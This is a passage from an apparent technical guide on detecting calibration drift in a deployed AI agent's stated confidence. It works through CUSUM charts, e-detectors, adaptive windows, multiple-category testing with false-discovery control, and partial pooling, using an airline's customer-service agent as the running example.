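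The chart signals when the total exceeds a limit, which Franck and colleagues find by simulation. At each step, they simulate 5,000 outcomes that succeed with exactly the stated probability, and score each one. They add each score to a total drawn at random from the previous step's simulated totals that stayed below the previous limit. The new limit is the value that a chosen share, such as 0.5%, of these new totals exceed. With that share, a calibrated agent that has not yet set off a false alarm has about a 0.5% chance of doing so at each step, whatever confidences it states.

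For an agent that always states 90%, a fixed limit and whole-number scores are enough. A failure should count about six times as much as a success, so the airline can add 6 for each failure and subtract 1 for each success. These scores give almost exactly the likelihood-ratio chart for a rival success rate of 80.6%. Two successes, a failure, two more successes and another failure would give totals of 0, 0, 6, 5, 4 and 10.

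### How quickly the chart signals

The average run length is the mean number of steps before a chart signals. If the false-alarm probability is 0.5% per step, the average run length should be about 200 for a calibrated model. In simulations by Franck and colleagues, it was between 205 and 234, slightly higher because outcomes are whole numbers. When they shifted or scaled the log-odds by a factor of two, with one task per step, the chart signalled after 28 to 43 steps on average.

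Those simulations drew confidences evenly from 0 to 1, but a deployed agent's confidences are unlikely to be spread that way. The table gives the delays for an agent that always states 90%, calculated using exact probabilities. The delays for overconfidence use the chart above with a signal at 19, which gives a calibrated agent an average run length of 216. The delays for underconfidence use a chart that adds 1 for a success, subtracts 12 for a failure and signals at 34, which gives a calibrated agent an average run length of 221.

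| Change in the true odds | Average delay, confidences spread evenly | True success rate when the agent states 90% | Average delay, always 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved (d = 1/2) | 38 | 81.8% | 42 |
| Doubled (d = 2) | 37 | 94.7% | 72 |
| Square root (c = 1/2) | 28 | 75.0% | 23 |
| Squared (c = 2) | 43 | 98.8% | 39 |

At a stated confidence of 90%, overconfidence takes about as long to detect as in the published simulation. A doubling of the odds of success takes twice as long to detect, because it raises a 90% success rate by less than 5 points, compared with 17 points for a 50% rate. Detection is even harder at higher confidences. At a stated 99%, halving the odds lowers the success rate by only 1 point, and each task provides about an eighth as much evidence as at 90%.

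The published figures are also a little rough because Franck and colleagues drew a single sequence of confidences for each setting and varied only the outcomes. One unusual confidence could therefore affect thousands of simulated runs. With squared odds, the 10th and 25th percentiles of the delay were both exactly 26 steps.

They also tested the chart on the photographs of vehicles and animals, after leaving birds and aeroplanes out of the network's training and recalibration. They set a much stricter false-alarm rate of 0.001% per step, and the chart ran for 3,500 images without a signal. Birds and aeroplanes then began to make up half of the images, and the chart signalled 32 images later. In a deployment, new kinds of task would probably arrive more gradually, so the delay would be longer.

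Charts detected the change when their rival was a shift up or a scale below 1, but missed it when the rival was a shift down or a scale above 1. An airline that runs only an overconfidence chart will miss a change toward underconfidence, though that is the less serious mistake.

Unlike many drift detectors, this chart doesn't need to be fitted to past data, because its baseline is the stated confidence. The Page–Hinkley test, popular in machine learning, uses the same arithmetic, but its users commonly take the average of all past observations as the baseline. That average moves towards the new level after a change, which hides part of the change. If the agent was overconfident from the start, however, a chart with a fixed baseline will signal repeatedly for a fault the airline already knows about. Franck and colleagues therefore check calibration first, correct the confidences if necessary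 and monitor the corrected ones.

### What an average run length promises

An average run length of 1,000 means that the first false alarm takes 1,000 tasks on average, so it can still come much earlier. For example, a monitor that signals at the first task with probability one half, and otherwise at task 1,999, has an average run length of 1,000, but half of its users get a false alarm immediately. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, points out that a long average run length allows false alarms to be concentrated early in this way, and also allows a false alarm to be certain eventually.

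CUSUM charts do much better than the coin, but the time until a false alarm still varies widely. In Franck and colleagues' simulations with one task per step, the average was well over 200 steps, but a tenth of the false alarms came within about 40.

A monitor can instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, as the running product does. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) explains that under this stricter limit, the detection delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so it has no maximum. The delay grows because the monitor has to spread a fixed allowance for false alarms over an endless future, which leaves smaller shares for later dates. If the monitor limits the average run length, the delay need not depend on when the change happens.

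### Starting a new test at every task

The method of Shin and colleagues, the e-detector, can guarantee an average run length without any simulation. Imagine that a new doubter arrives at every task with $1 and bets against the agent's stated confidence from then on. The e-detector is the doubters' combined wealth. If L is the e-value of the latest task, the combined wealth is

M_t = L_t · (M_(t−1) + 1), starting from M_0 = 0

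If the agent is calibrated, the bets are fair, so the doubters' total wealth equals, on average, the total they brought. Each doubter brings $1, so by the time their wealth reaches $1,000, an average of at least 1,000 doubters must have arrived. Because one doubter arrives per task, raising an alarm at $1,000 guarantees an average run length (the mean number of tasks before a false alarm) of at least 1,000 tasks.

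A second version follows only the richest doubter:

M_t = L_t · max(M_(t−1), 1)

If we follow only the richest doubter, the logarithm of the wealth matches the CUSUM chart except in when it resets. The same threshold is valid for this version but can be far stricter than necessary. On the chart that adds 6 for a failure, signalling at 48 corresponds to a wealth of about $200, and exact calculation gives an average run length of about 7,600 tasks. The general guarantee would require a wealth of $7,600 for the same run length. Shin and colleagues recommend the combined version when nobody can calculate an exact limit, because it never signals later than the richest-doubter version at the same threshold.

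The combined version is only slightly slower than a CUSUM chart with an exactly calculated limit. With a threshold of 7,300 (one year of tasks at 20 a day), it would detect a drop from 90% to 80% after roughly 120 tasks on average, while the CUSUM chart takes 105.

Shin and colleagues applied a version of their method to the points differences of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They set the average run length to at least 1,000 games, more than ten seasons, and the detector signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. A guaranteed threshold is appealing here because the team's results varied too much from year to year to simulate what "no change" would look like.

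Ramdas proves that e-detectors also prevent the front-loading in the coin example. For a threshold b and any number of tasks t,

Pr(false alarm within t tasks) ≤ t/b

This suits an airline that plans a year at a time. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% over 7,300 tasks, it would set b to 7,300/0.05 = 146,000. Detecting the 10-point drop would then take roughly 190 tasks instead of 120. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the threshold, making the threshold 20 times as high adds less than four days.

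### A guarantee for the whole deployment

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, keeps the stricter lifetime promise with a monitor called PITMonitor. It also restarts its bets at every observation, but it divides a single $1 stake among all possible start times. The bet that starts at observation t gets

w_t = 1 / (t(t+1))

so the first gets 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. The shares add up to exactly 1, however long the monitor runs, and the total is easy to update:

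M_t = L_t · (M_(t−1) + w_t)

If an alarm sounds when the total reaches 20, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 5%. But a bet that starts at task 1,000 has only a millionth of the stake, so it must grow 20-million-fold to trigger the alarm on its own.

If the airline used these shares with its own e-values for the 90% agent, that growth would take about 380 tasks after a drop to 80%. Bets that start on nearby tasks bring the average down to roughly 300 tasks. Each tenfold increase in the agent's age adds about 100 tasks. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, use shares that shrink more slowly, which roughly halves this increase. The delay still grows with the logarithm of the agent's age.

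PITMonitor bets on ranks rather than on the stated confidence. For each observation, it calculates the probability that the forecast gave to a value no higher than the one observed, then ranks this probability among all the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor keeps a histogram of past ranks and bets that the next one will fall where they have clustered.

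PITMonitor detects only changes in calibration. If an agent has been overconfident by 20 points since its first day, its pattern of ranks is stable, and PITMonitor is designed to ignore stable patterns. It can also raise an alarm when calibration improves, although Farran notes that the histogram shows the direction of the change afterwards. Pass-or-fail outcomes from an agent that mostly reports the same few confidence levels would produce many ties, which the monitor has to break at random, so two people running it on the same record could get alarms at different times.

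A change that follows a long stable period is especially hard for PITMonitor to detect. By then the histogram has settled into its pre-change shape. Each new observation is also added to the set used to rank later ones, so the ranks gradually return to normal. If the bets grow too slowly, the evidence can fade before the monitor signals.

### Adaptive windows and the benchmark

Another way to forget old data is to look only at a window of recent tasks. The window's size affects which gaps the airline can detect. By the sample-size formula, a 69-task window has an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap in one test but will often miss a 5-point gap. A 253-task window can detect the smaller gap, but after a sudden large change it still includes old successes that partly hide the new gap. Shin and colleagues note that the best size depends on how large the change is, which nobody knows beforehand.

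ADWIN, a popular detector, adjusts its window size automatically. According to *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023), the window grows while nothing changes. After each observation, ADWIN checks whether the window can be split into an older and a newer part with clearly different averages. If so, it signals a change and discards the older part. To monitor calibration, the airline could give it stated confidence minus outcome for each task. Like PITMonitor, it would then detect changes in the average gap, but not detect a gap that had always been there.

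Farran compared PITMonitor with ADWIN and six other detectors on 10,000 artificial streams of numerical predictions. Each stream had 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after it.

| | False alarms before the change | Average delay, abrupt change | Average delay, gradual change | Average delay, change spreading in three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
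| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |

ADWIN was faster in every case and had fewer false alarms. Farran objects that its 0.9% false-alarm rate applies only to these 2,500 observations. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) lists ADWIN's guarantees on false positives and false negatives among its strengths, but according to Farran the false-alarm guarantee covers a single window. As the stream gets longer, the number of comparisons grows without limit, and the chance of a false alarm rises. That is a good reason to prefer PITMonitor for a system that will run unattended for years, but the benchmark's streams are too short to test it.

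Like ADWIN, the six other detectors ran with their default settings, and four of them raised false alarms on about 90% or more of the streams. Page–Hinkley did so on 99.6%. It is a form of CUSUM chart, so this result mostly shows the risk of using an alarm limit without matching it to the data.

*What Changed?* (2026) tried to make the comparison fairer by tuning each detector until it raised no false alarms on unchanging streams. With this tuning, ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in one standard artificial stream, and Page–Hinkley missed all of them. An anytime-valid e-process in the same paper had no false alarms, but its delay was 20% longer. ADWIN's advantage therefore depends on the kind of change and on how much weight a benchmark gives to false alarms.

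A detector's results also depend on the scoring rules. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) proposes counting an alarm as a detection only if it comes within a set maximum delay after the change. Later alarms count as false, and further alarms within the period count as repeats. With a maximum of 1,000 observations, many of PITMonitor's detections of the three-stage change would become false alarms. An airline should base this maximum on its own costs. At 20 tasks a day, a delay of 1,919 tasks would leave an overconfident agent undetected for about three months.

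### Monitors that look for one kind of fault

A monitor can gain power or clarity by ignoring faults that don't matter to its user. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, argues that safety checks should reject overconfidence and accept caution. One recipe monitors a robot whose estimates of its own position don't account for its sideways drift. At each step, the monitor picks a random direction and checks whether the robot's true position in that direction lies within its 90% interval. It multiplies the e-values from these checks and signals when the product reaches 20.

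Valentin ran the robot 20 times at each of three strengths of drift, for 500 steps per run. The monitor signalled in no runs with half the baseline drift, 3 with the baseline drift, and 9 with double the baseline. In those 9 runs, the median time to signal was about 143 steps. The monitor missed even the strongest drift in 11 of 20 runs, partly because it uses random directions, many of which are nearly perpendicular to the drift and pick up little of it. The drift was also present from the first step, which is the easiest case for a product that never restarts. After a long calibrated period, the product would have shrunk and would have to recover before the monitor could signal, as in the airline's original test.

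*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates a change in the overall level of outcomes from a change in what the scores mean. When interest rates fall, many more people repay their mortgages early, and a model's predictions become too low across the board. The model may still be just as good at telling which borrowers will repay early. In the odds function, the shift d corresponds to the overall level, and the scale c, which Xu calls the slope, corresponds to how well the model tells borrowers apart.

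To isolate the slope, Xu takes the number of repayments each month as given and considers only which loans were repaid. This comparison depends on the scale but not on the shift, as two of the airline's tasks show. Suppose the agent states 90% on one and 60% on the other, and exactly one succeeds. The odds are 9 and 1.5, so the 90% task is 9/1.5 = 6 times as likely to be the successful one, a probability of 86%. If a shift halves both odds, the ratio is still 6. If the scale drops to 0.5, the ratio becomes √6, and the probability falls to 71%.

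To detect a change in the slope, Xu starts a new interval estimate every month and signals when no slope lies in all the intervals. If the slope never changes, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months. On American mortgages from 2016 onwards, a separate monitor of the level signalled in January 2018 for both a model that Xu retrained every year and one frozen in 2015. The slope rule signalled a decline for the frozen model in April 2018 and an increase for the retrained one in August 2019.

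Ignoring the level makes a monitor slower to detect a change in the slope. In simulations with 4,000 loans a month, a slope monitor that restarts its bets every month detected a large drop in the slope after a median of 45 months, compared with 16 for an ordinary CUSUM chart of the scores. However, the CUSUM chart also signalled in 81% of runs in which only the level had changed, while the slope monitor signalled in none of them.

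This approach would be of little use for an agent that states 90% on nearly every task. If all the confidences are equal, every task is equally likely to be among the failures, so knowing which ones failed doesn't help estimate the slope. The airline would have to monitor the level instead, for which it could use the simple CUSUM chart.

### A design for 20 graded tasks a day

For an agent that usually states 90%, the airline can use the chart that adds 6 for a failure and subtracts 1 for a success. The airline's main decision is how high the total must get before the chart signals. The table gives the exact average number of tasks before a signal, and how long that takes at 20 tasks a day, seven days a week. The averages assume the total is at zero when the change happens, which is the least favourable starting point.

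| True success rate | Signal at 48 | Signal at 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (calibrated) | 7,600 tasks (one year) | 154,000 tasks (21 years) |
| 88% | 1,430 tasks (10 weeks) | 7,800 tasks (13 months) |
| 85% | 320 tasks (16 days) | 670 tasks (5 weeks) |
| 80% | 105 tasks (5 days) | 173 tasks (9 days) |
| 70% | 43 tasks (2 days) | 67 tasks (3 days) |

With a signal at 48, the airline will catch a 10-point drop within a week about 80% of the time, a 5-point drop within a month about 90% of the time and a 2-point drop within a quarter about 70% of the time. But an average of one false alarm a year means a 62% chance of at least one in any given year.

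Signalling at 75 lowers that chance to under 5% and adds only about four days to the detection of a 10-point drop. This is the better choice if the airline mainly fears large faults or if investigating an alarm is expensive, but a poor one if a 2-point drop matters, since detecting it would take more than a year. To catch small drops, the airline could add a slower chart that scores 8 for a failure and signals at 120. A calibrated agent would set it off about once a year, and it would detect a 2-point drop in about seven weeks instead of ten. Running it alongside the first chart could double the false alarms.

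When a chart signals, the last time its total was zero is a rough estimate of when the fault began. If the total has not returned to zero since the first few tasks, the agent was probably overconfident from the start.

These figures depend on accurate grades. If the grader gets 5% of successes and 5% of failures wrong, the chart that signals at 48 will raise a false alarm about once every 470 tasks, or roughly every three weeks, unless the airline corrects its baseline for the errors. The delays are also measured from when the grades arrive, so a four-week wait for grades adds four weeks to each delay.

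## Checking many kinds of task at once

An agent can be calibrated on average and miscalibrated on every kind of task it does. Suppose an agent always reports 90% confidence but succeeds on 95% of refunds and 80% of rebookings. Over 200 refunds and 100 rebookings, it succeeds 90% of the time, which matches its stated confidence, yet it is underconfident by 5 points on refunds and overconfident by 10 on rebookings. Grouping tasks by stated confidence doesn't reveal this, because both kinds fall into the same group.

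The error costs the airline money, because rebookings fail 20% of the time, above the 15% at which a check pays for itself, but the overall record gives the airline no reason to check them. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, warn that predictions can be well calibrated over a whole population without being well calibrated in a particular part of it. Predictions are multicalibrated if they are calibrated in every one of a set of groups.

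The airline therefore has to test each category separately. But each category has only a fraction of the data, and every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Why small categories look worse

Suppose the airline has 1,000 graded tasks, spread evenly over 20 categories. The agent is perfectly calibrated and uses ten confidence values close to 90% equally often, so any ECE the airline measures is noise. The ECE measured on all 1,000 tasks averages 2.4 points. Each category has only 50 tasks, or five at each confidence value, and the ECE measured within a category averages 11.8 points.

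When categories differ in size, the smaller ones also tend to look less calibrated because their estimates are noisier. Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, found this in models that detect malignant skin lesions. Their data had about 20 times as many light-skinned cases as dark-skinned ones, and the models seemed better calibrated for light-skinned patients on several measures. When they cut the larger group down to the size of the smaller one, the differences disappeared.

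Cutting a group down also makes real differences harder to detect, so this alone didn't prove the gap was spurious. They therefore repeated the comparison on simulated data with known probabilities. The ECE of a calibrated model was clearly higher on a tenth of the test set than on all of it, but the effect was much weaker for a badly miscalibrated model.

Ties in stated confidence can add to the problem, and agents that repeat a few round numbers produce many of them. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports that a preliminary version had found significant calibration gaps between groups of people. The software had handled tied scores badly when sorting predictions into equal-size bins. With a method that handled ties properly, every group's measured error fell by a factor of two to four, and no gap remained significant.

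*Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) proposes replacing the observed absolute gap with the true gap that would produce it on average. For a category with 50 tasks at 90%, the sampling error is 4.2 points, so a calibrated agent has an average absolute gap of about 3.4 points. The correction turns an observed gap of 3.4 points or less into zero, one of 4 points into 2.6, and one of 6 points into 5.6. In the paper's tests, the version that shrinks the whole calibration curve by a single factor removed the most bias, but it could slightly increase the typical error when there was little bias to remove.

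The airline can avoid the bias by comparing average gaps with their signs kept. But the noise remains, and it matters most for whichever category looks worst.

### The worst-looking category

Suppose the agent always states 90% and is calibrated in all 20 categories, with 50 graded tasks in each. A typical category has five failures. The worst has 9.3 on average, so its observed success rate is about 81%. The 8.5-point gap from the stated 90% is entirely due to chance.

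Now suppose one category really has a 10-point gap. It will have more failures than every other category only about 53% of the time. When it does, its measured gap averages about 14 points, because it is more likely to come out worst when chance has added to its failures. An airline that corrected the agent's confidence by the full 14 points would overcorrect.

The choice of measure also affects which category ranks worst. If each category's error is weighted by its share of the tasks, a category with 2% of the tasks and a 30-point gap adds only 0.6 points to the total. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports the largest error within any group, regardless of the group's size. But the largest error tends to come from small groups, whose estimates are noisy.

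Guy and colleagues divide each group's error by its noise and then take the maximum. For an agent that always states 90%, this means dividing the gap between 90% and each category's success rate by that category's sampling error. The 100 rebookings have a gap of 10 points and a sampling error of 3.0 points, which gives 3.3. The 200 refunds give 2.4. Ten baggage claims with three failures have a gap of 20 points but a sampling error of 9.5 points, which gives 2.1. Rebookings therefore rank highest, although their gap is half as large as the one for baggage claims. Guy and colleagues found that the measure is mostly noise without this division.

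### Agents that give a probability for every answer

A similar problem arises when an agent spreads its probability over several possible answers. An agent that forwards customers' messages to one of ten departments might give 90% to baggage and divide the other 10% among the rest. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, distinguish three kinds of calibration:

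- Top-label calibration concerns only the answer with the highest probability, and works like the stated confidence used so far.
- Class-wise calibration takes each answer separately. Of all the messages given a 10% chance of belonging to baggage, a tenth should belong there.
- Canonical calibration concerns the full distribution. Among messages given the same ten probabilities, the departments should occur in those proportions.

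Averaging the error over classes makes a given fault look smaller as the number of classes grows. Suppose the agent gives its top answer a probability of 90% and that answer is right 80% of the time, with top answers and mistakes spread evenly over K classes. The top-label error is 10 percentage points, but the class-wise average is 20/K points, which is 2 points for ten classes and 0.2 for a hundred.

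The bias from noise also shrinks if the airline averages it over classes, but grows if the airline adds it up. The table shows both for a calibrated agent that gives every class the same probability on each of 100 tasks.

| Number of classes | Average bias per class | Total bias over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 points | 8 points |
| 10 | 2.4 points | 24 points |
| 100 | 0.7 points | 73 points |

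A class-wise error of 1 point can therefore be negligible with two classes and serious with a hundred.

Canonical calibration is much harder to measure. Lee and colleagues divide the possible distributions into small cells. With m divisions per dimension, K classes need m^(K−1) cells. The smallest error they can detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−2s/(4s+K−1)), where s is the smoothness of the calibration curve. The table uses ten divisions per dimension and s = 1.

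| Possible answers | Cells | Detectable error shrinks as | Tasks needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | n^−0.40 | 5.7 times as many |
| 3 | 100 | n^−0.33 | 8 times as many |
| 5 | 10,000 | n^−0.25 | 16 times as many |
| 10 | 1 billion | n^−0.15 | 91 times as many |

When occupied cells far outnumber repeated predictions, nearly every task has a cell to itself, and a calibrated agent's plain squared error averages 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities. If the agent puts 90% on one department and splits the rest evenly among nine others, that average is 0.19, and it stays there until there are enough tasks to fill the cells.

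Popordanoska and colleagues average the outcomes of tasks with similar distributions instead of sorting tasks into cells. They prove that the bias of their estimator eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but this rate doesn't give the size of the bias at 200 tasks. The method also needs tasks with similar distributions, which become harder to find as classes are added. An airline that acts only on the agent's chosen department can avoid this problem by checking top-label calibration.

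### Twenty tests on one agent

If the airline tests 20 categories at a 5% false-alarm rate each and the tests are independent, a fully calibrated agent has a

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

chance of setting off at least one false alarm. Exact tests do a little better because failures come in whole numbers. With 50 tasks per category and a threshold of ten failures, the chance is 39%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate among the tests, as with the separate tests at each confidence value. With 20 categories, each test is allowed a false-alarm rate of 5%/20 = 0.25%. The chance of any false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most 5% even if the categories depend on one another.

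In the sample-size formula, z_a rises from 1.645 to 2.807. To detect a success rate of 80% at a stated confidence of 90%, the airline then needs

((2.807 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1)² = 139 tasks

in each category, about twice the 69 for a single test.

| Categories | False-alarm rate per category | Tasks per category | Tasks in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 69 | 69 |
| 5 | 1% | 107 | 535 |
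| 20 | 0.25% | 139 | 2,780 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 175 | 17,500 |

As in the single test, exact probabilities would raise these figures somewhat. The correction requires fairly little extra data, since going from 20 categories to 100 adds only 36 tasks per category. The total grows mainly because every category needs its own full sample. At 20 graded tasks a day, each of 20 equal categories gets one task a day, so the test takes 139 days.

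If some categories are rare, a random sample of all tasks will include few tasks from them. The airline usually knows a task's category before grading it, so it can grade equal numbers from each category and reweight the results when it estimates the overall gap.

The same correction works for tests that run after every task. The airline keeps a separate product of e-values for each category and raises the threshold from 20 to 400. If a category has a 10-point gap, the logarithm of its product grows by 0.0444 per task, so the expected time to an alarm in that category rises from 67 tasks to ln(400)/0.0444, or about 135. The chance that any category ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%.

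CUSUM charts need a different calculation. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that setting the average run length of each chart limits the average number of false alarms across all the charts, but not the proportion of alarms that are false. With one task a day in each category, a chart that signals at 48 would raise a false alarm about once in 21 years. Twenty such charts together would raise about one a year, the same rate as a single chart for all tasks. A category's own chart would take 105 days to detect a 10-point drop confined to that category, while the single chart would detect the same drop across every category in five days.

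### Controlling the share of false findings

Bonferroni is strict because it limits the chance of even one false alarm. If an alarm only leads someone to read a few transcripts, the airline may accept some false alarms as long as most alarms are real. The false discovery rate is the average share of flagged categories that are in fact fine, counting the share as zero when there are no flags.

The standard way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies to groups of people. The airline sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k·α/m, where m is the number of categories, and flags the first k categories. With 20 categories and a rate of 5%, the limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.010 and so on. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0004,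 0.003, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.04, and the rest are larger than 0.05. The airline flags four categories, whereas Bonferroni would flag only the first.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that if every category is calibrated, any flag is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of raising at least one flag. The procedure therefore still limits a fully calibrated agent's chance of being flagged to 5%, and it is more lenient only when some categories are miscalibrated. The paper also tests whether each group's gap exceeds a tolerance, rather than whether there is any gap. An airline with a break-even point of 85% could do the same, since with enough tasks almost every category will show a tiny gap.

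The procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence. Separate categories give independent p-values if tasks are independent, but a booking outage could affect several categories at once. A version for e-values, called e-BH, allows any dependence. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, state the rule. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest, find the largest k for which

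(k-th largest e-value) ≥ m / (k·α)

and flag the top k. With 20 categories at 5%, the airline can flag one category at 400, two if both have reached 200, or five if all have reached 80. At a 10-point gap, a product takes about 99 tasks on average to reach 80, instead of 135 to reach 400.

The airline can apply this rule to the current products at any time, but Wang and colleagues found that the guarantee may fail if each product is valid only given its own category's record and the airline decides when to stop by looking at all the categories. For example, if refund failures in the morning make rebooking failures likely in the afternoon, the refund record contains information that the rebooking product ignores. They prove that the guarantee holds if earlier outcomes, in any category, add no information about a new task once its own description is known. This condition still allows tasks that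 happen at the same moment to depend on one another.

Flags can also disappear as more data comes in. With two categories at 5%, the rule flags both if both products are at least 20, or one alone if its product is at least 40. Suppose the products are 30 and 25, so the airline flags both. If the second then drops to 15, the first loses its flag too, even though its product is still 30. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, argue that researchers should never lose a finding by collecting more data.

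The obvious fix is to use the highest value each product has reached. Tavyrikov and colleagues constructed an example in which this raises the false discovery rate to about 1.08 times its limit. They restore the guarantee by shrinking the highest value first, for instance by taking its square root and subtracting 1. To count as 400, a product would then have to reach about 161,000, which takes 270 tasks instead of 135. In their simulation with 200 hypotheses, using the unadjusted highest values still kept the false discovery rate within the limit. For an airline that treats flags as reasons to investigate, accepting the small excess in the constructed example is probably better than doubling the wait.

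E-values also let the airline use earlier results to decide which categories to grade next. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) uses e-BH with data collection that responds to earlier results. After a round of equal sampling, the airline could grade more tasks from the categories whose products are growing.

### Is any category at fault?

Sometimes the airline only needs to know whether the agent is miscalibrated in at least one category, such as before renewing a contract. It can then average the 20 products and signal when the average reaches 20. Vovk and Wang (2019) prove in *E-values* that the average of e-values is an e-value however they depend on one another, and that essentially no other rule that treats them all alike does better without further assumptions.

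If one category is at fault and the other products have shrunk almost to zero, its product has to reach about 400 by itself, so averaging is no faster than Bonferroni. If three categories have products of 150 each, the average is at least 450/20 = 22.5, which is enough for a signal even though none of them has reached 400. But the signal doesn't identify which categories are faulty. The airline should average the current products, not their highest values so far, because the guarantee also fails for averages of highest values in Tavyrikov and colleagues' example.

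Multiplying the products is valid if the categories are independent, and it is much faster when they all share the same fault. If the agent is overconfident by 10 points everywhere, the combined product reaches 20 after about 67 tasks in total. But if only one category is at fault, the other 19 lower the product. For every task in the faulty category, which adds 0.044 to the logarithm, the 19 calibrated categories together subtract about 0.70. The airline can use the combined product to test for a shared fault alongside the average, giving each test half of the permitted false-alarm rate.

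### Categories added later

An airline that starts selling hotel rooms will need a new category, and the Bonferroni correction of dividing by 20 will no longer cover every test. *Online multiple testing with e-values* (Xu and Ramdas, 2023) presents a rule, e-LOND, that controls the false discovery rate for an endless stream of hypotheses, even if they depend on one another. The rule gives each new test a share of the 5% and increases that share as earlier tests produce findings.

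If the t-th category gets a share of 1/(t(t+1)), the twenty-first gets 1/462. With no earlier findings, its threshold is 20 × 462 = 9,240, and reaching it takes about 206 tasks if the gap is 10 points. One earlier finding halves the threshold and saves about 16 tasks. *e-GAI* (2025) criticizes e-LOND for being too conservative and losing power, and *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) gives a version that is never less powerful.

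These rules decide on each hypothesis when it arrives. *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (Fischer, Xu and Ramdas, 2024) gives a method that can reject a hypothesis at any later step, with the same guarantees as the ordinary procedures. This suits an agent's categories better, since a new category has no graded tasks when it first appears.

If the airline expects to add only a few categories, it would do better to reserve room for them. Planning for 40 categories from the start raises every threshold from 400 to 800. This adds about 16 tasks to the expected time to detect a 10-point gap, far fewer than the 206 tasks for a category added late under e-LOND.

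### Borrowing strength from other categories

A category with ten graded tasks provides very little information about its own gap, but the other categories provide some idea of which gaps are plausible. Partial pooling combines the two. It moves each category's estimate towards the overall average, and it moves thin categories furthest:

pooled gap = overall gap + w · (category's gap − overall gap)

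w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the category's sampling error and τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps between categories. The airline can estimate τ² by subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the observed gaps. If the observed gaps across 20 categories of 50 tasks each have a variance of 37 squared points, and sampling error accounts for 21 of these, then τ² is 16 and τ is 4 points.

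Suppose the overall gap is 2 points and a category has seven successes in ten tasks at a stated confidence of 90%. Its observed gap is 20 points, with a sampling error of 10.3 points, so w is 16/(16 + 106) = 0.13. The pooled estimate is 2 + 0.13 × 18 = 4.4 points. For categories of this size, pooling reduces the typical error from 10.3 points to 3.7, provided the true gaps vary by about 4 points around the average.

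The danger is that one category may differ from the others. Suppose the agent succeeds on only 70% of group bookings, a true gap of 20 points. The table shows the average pooled estimate.

| Graded group bookings | Weight on their own record (w) | Average pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 4.4 points |
| 50 | 0.43 | 9.8 points |
| 200 | 0.75 | 15.5 points |

With ten tasks, the airline would believe the gap is below its 5-point break-even level and would leave group bookings unchecked, even though 30% of them fail. Pooling therefore suits estimates, such as a corrected confidence for each category, but tests that raise an alarm about a category should use only that category's record, because pooling can hide an exceptional category.

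The same formula can use data from other deployments of the same model. Suppose a vendor reports that the agent's gap averages 8 points across other companies, with a standard deviation of 5, and the airline's first 20 tasks include 18 successes. The airline's data show no gap, but their sampling error is about 8.6 points, so w is 0.25 and the pooled estimate is 6 points. This is a sensible starting point if the other companies use the same version of the model with similar prompts, tools, tasks and grading. If they don't, the spread between them may understate how far the airline's gap could be from their average. The average gap would also look too small if the vendor reported only its successful customers.

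### Learning a multicalibrated predictor and auditing one

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that learning a multicalibrated predictor, with an error of at most ε in every group, takes about 1/ε³ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Ordinary calibration takes about 1/ε², because always predicting the average success rate is already calibrated. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data for multicalibration, compared with four times for ordinary calibration.

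The extra factor of 1/ε comes from detail that a constant prediction can ignore. In the hardest case, there are about 1/ε kinds of input, and the success rate of each is shifted up or down by about ε. The groups are chosen so that a predictor can be calibrated on all of them only if it gets most of these shifts right. Detecting each shift takes about 1/ε² samples, so the total is about 1/ε³. If the number of groups is fixed, the exponent drops back to 2. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to predictors that report k linked quantities (k ≥ 2) and finds that they take about 1/ε^(k+2) samples. Predicting a mean, a variance and a measure of skewness together therefore takes about 1/ε⁵.

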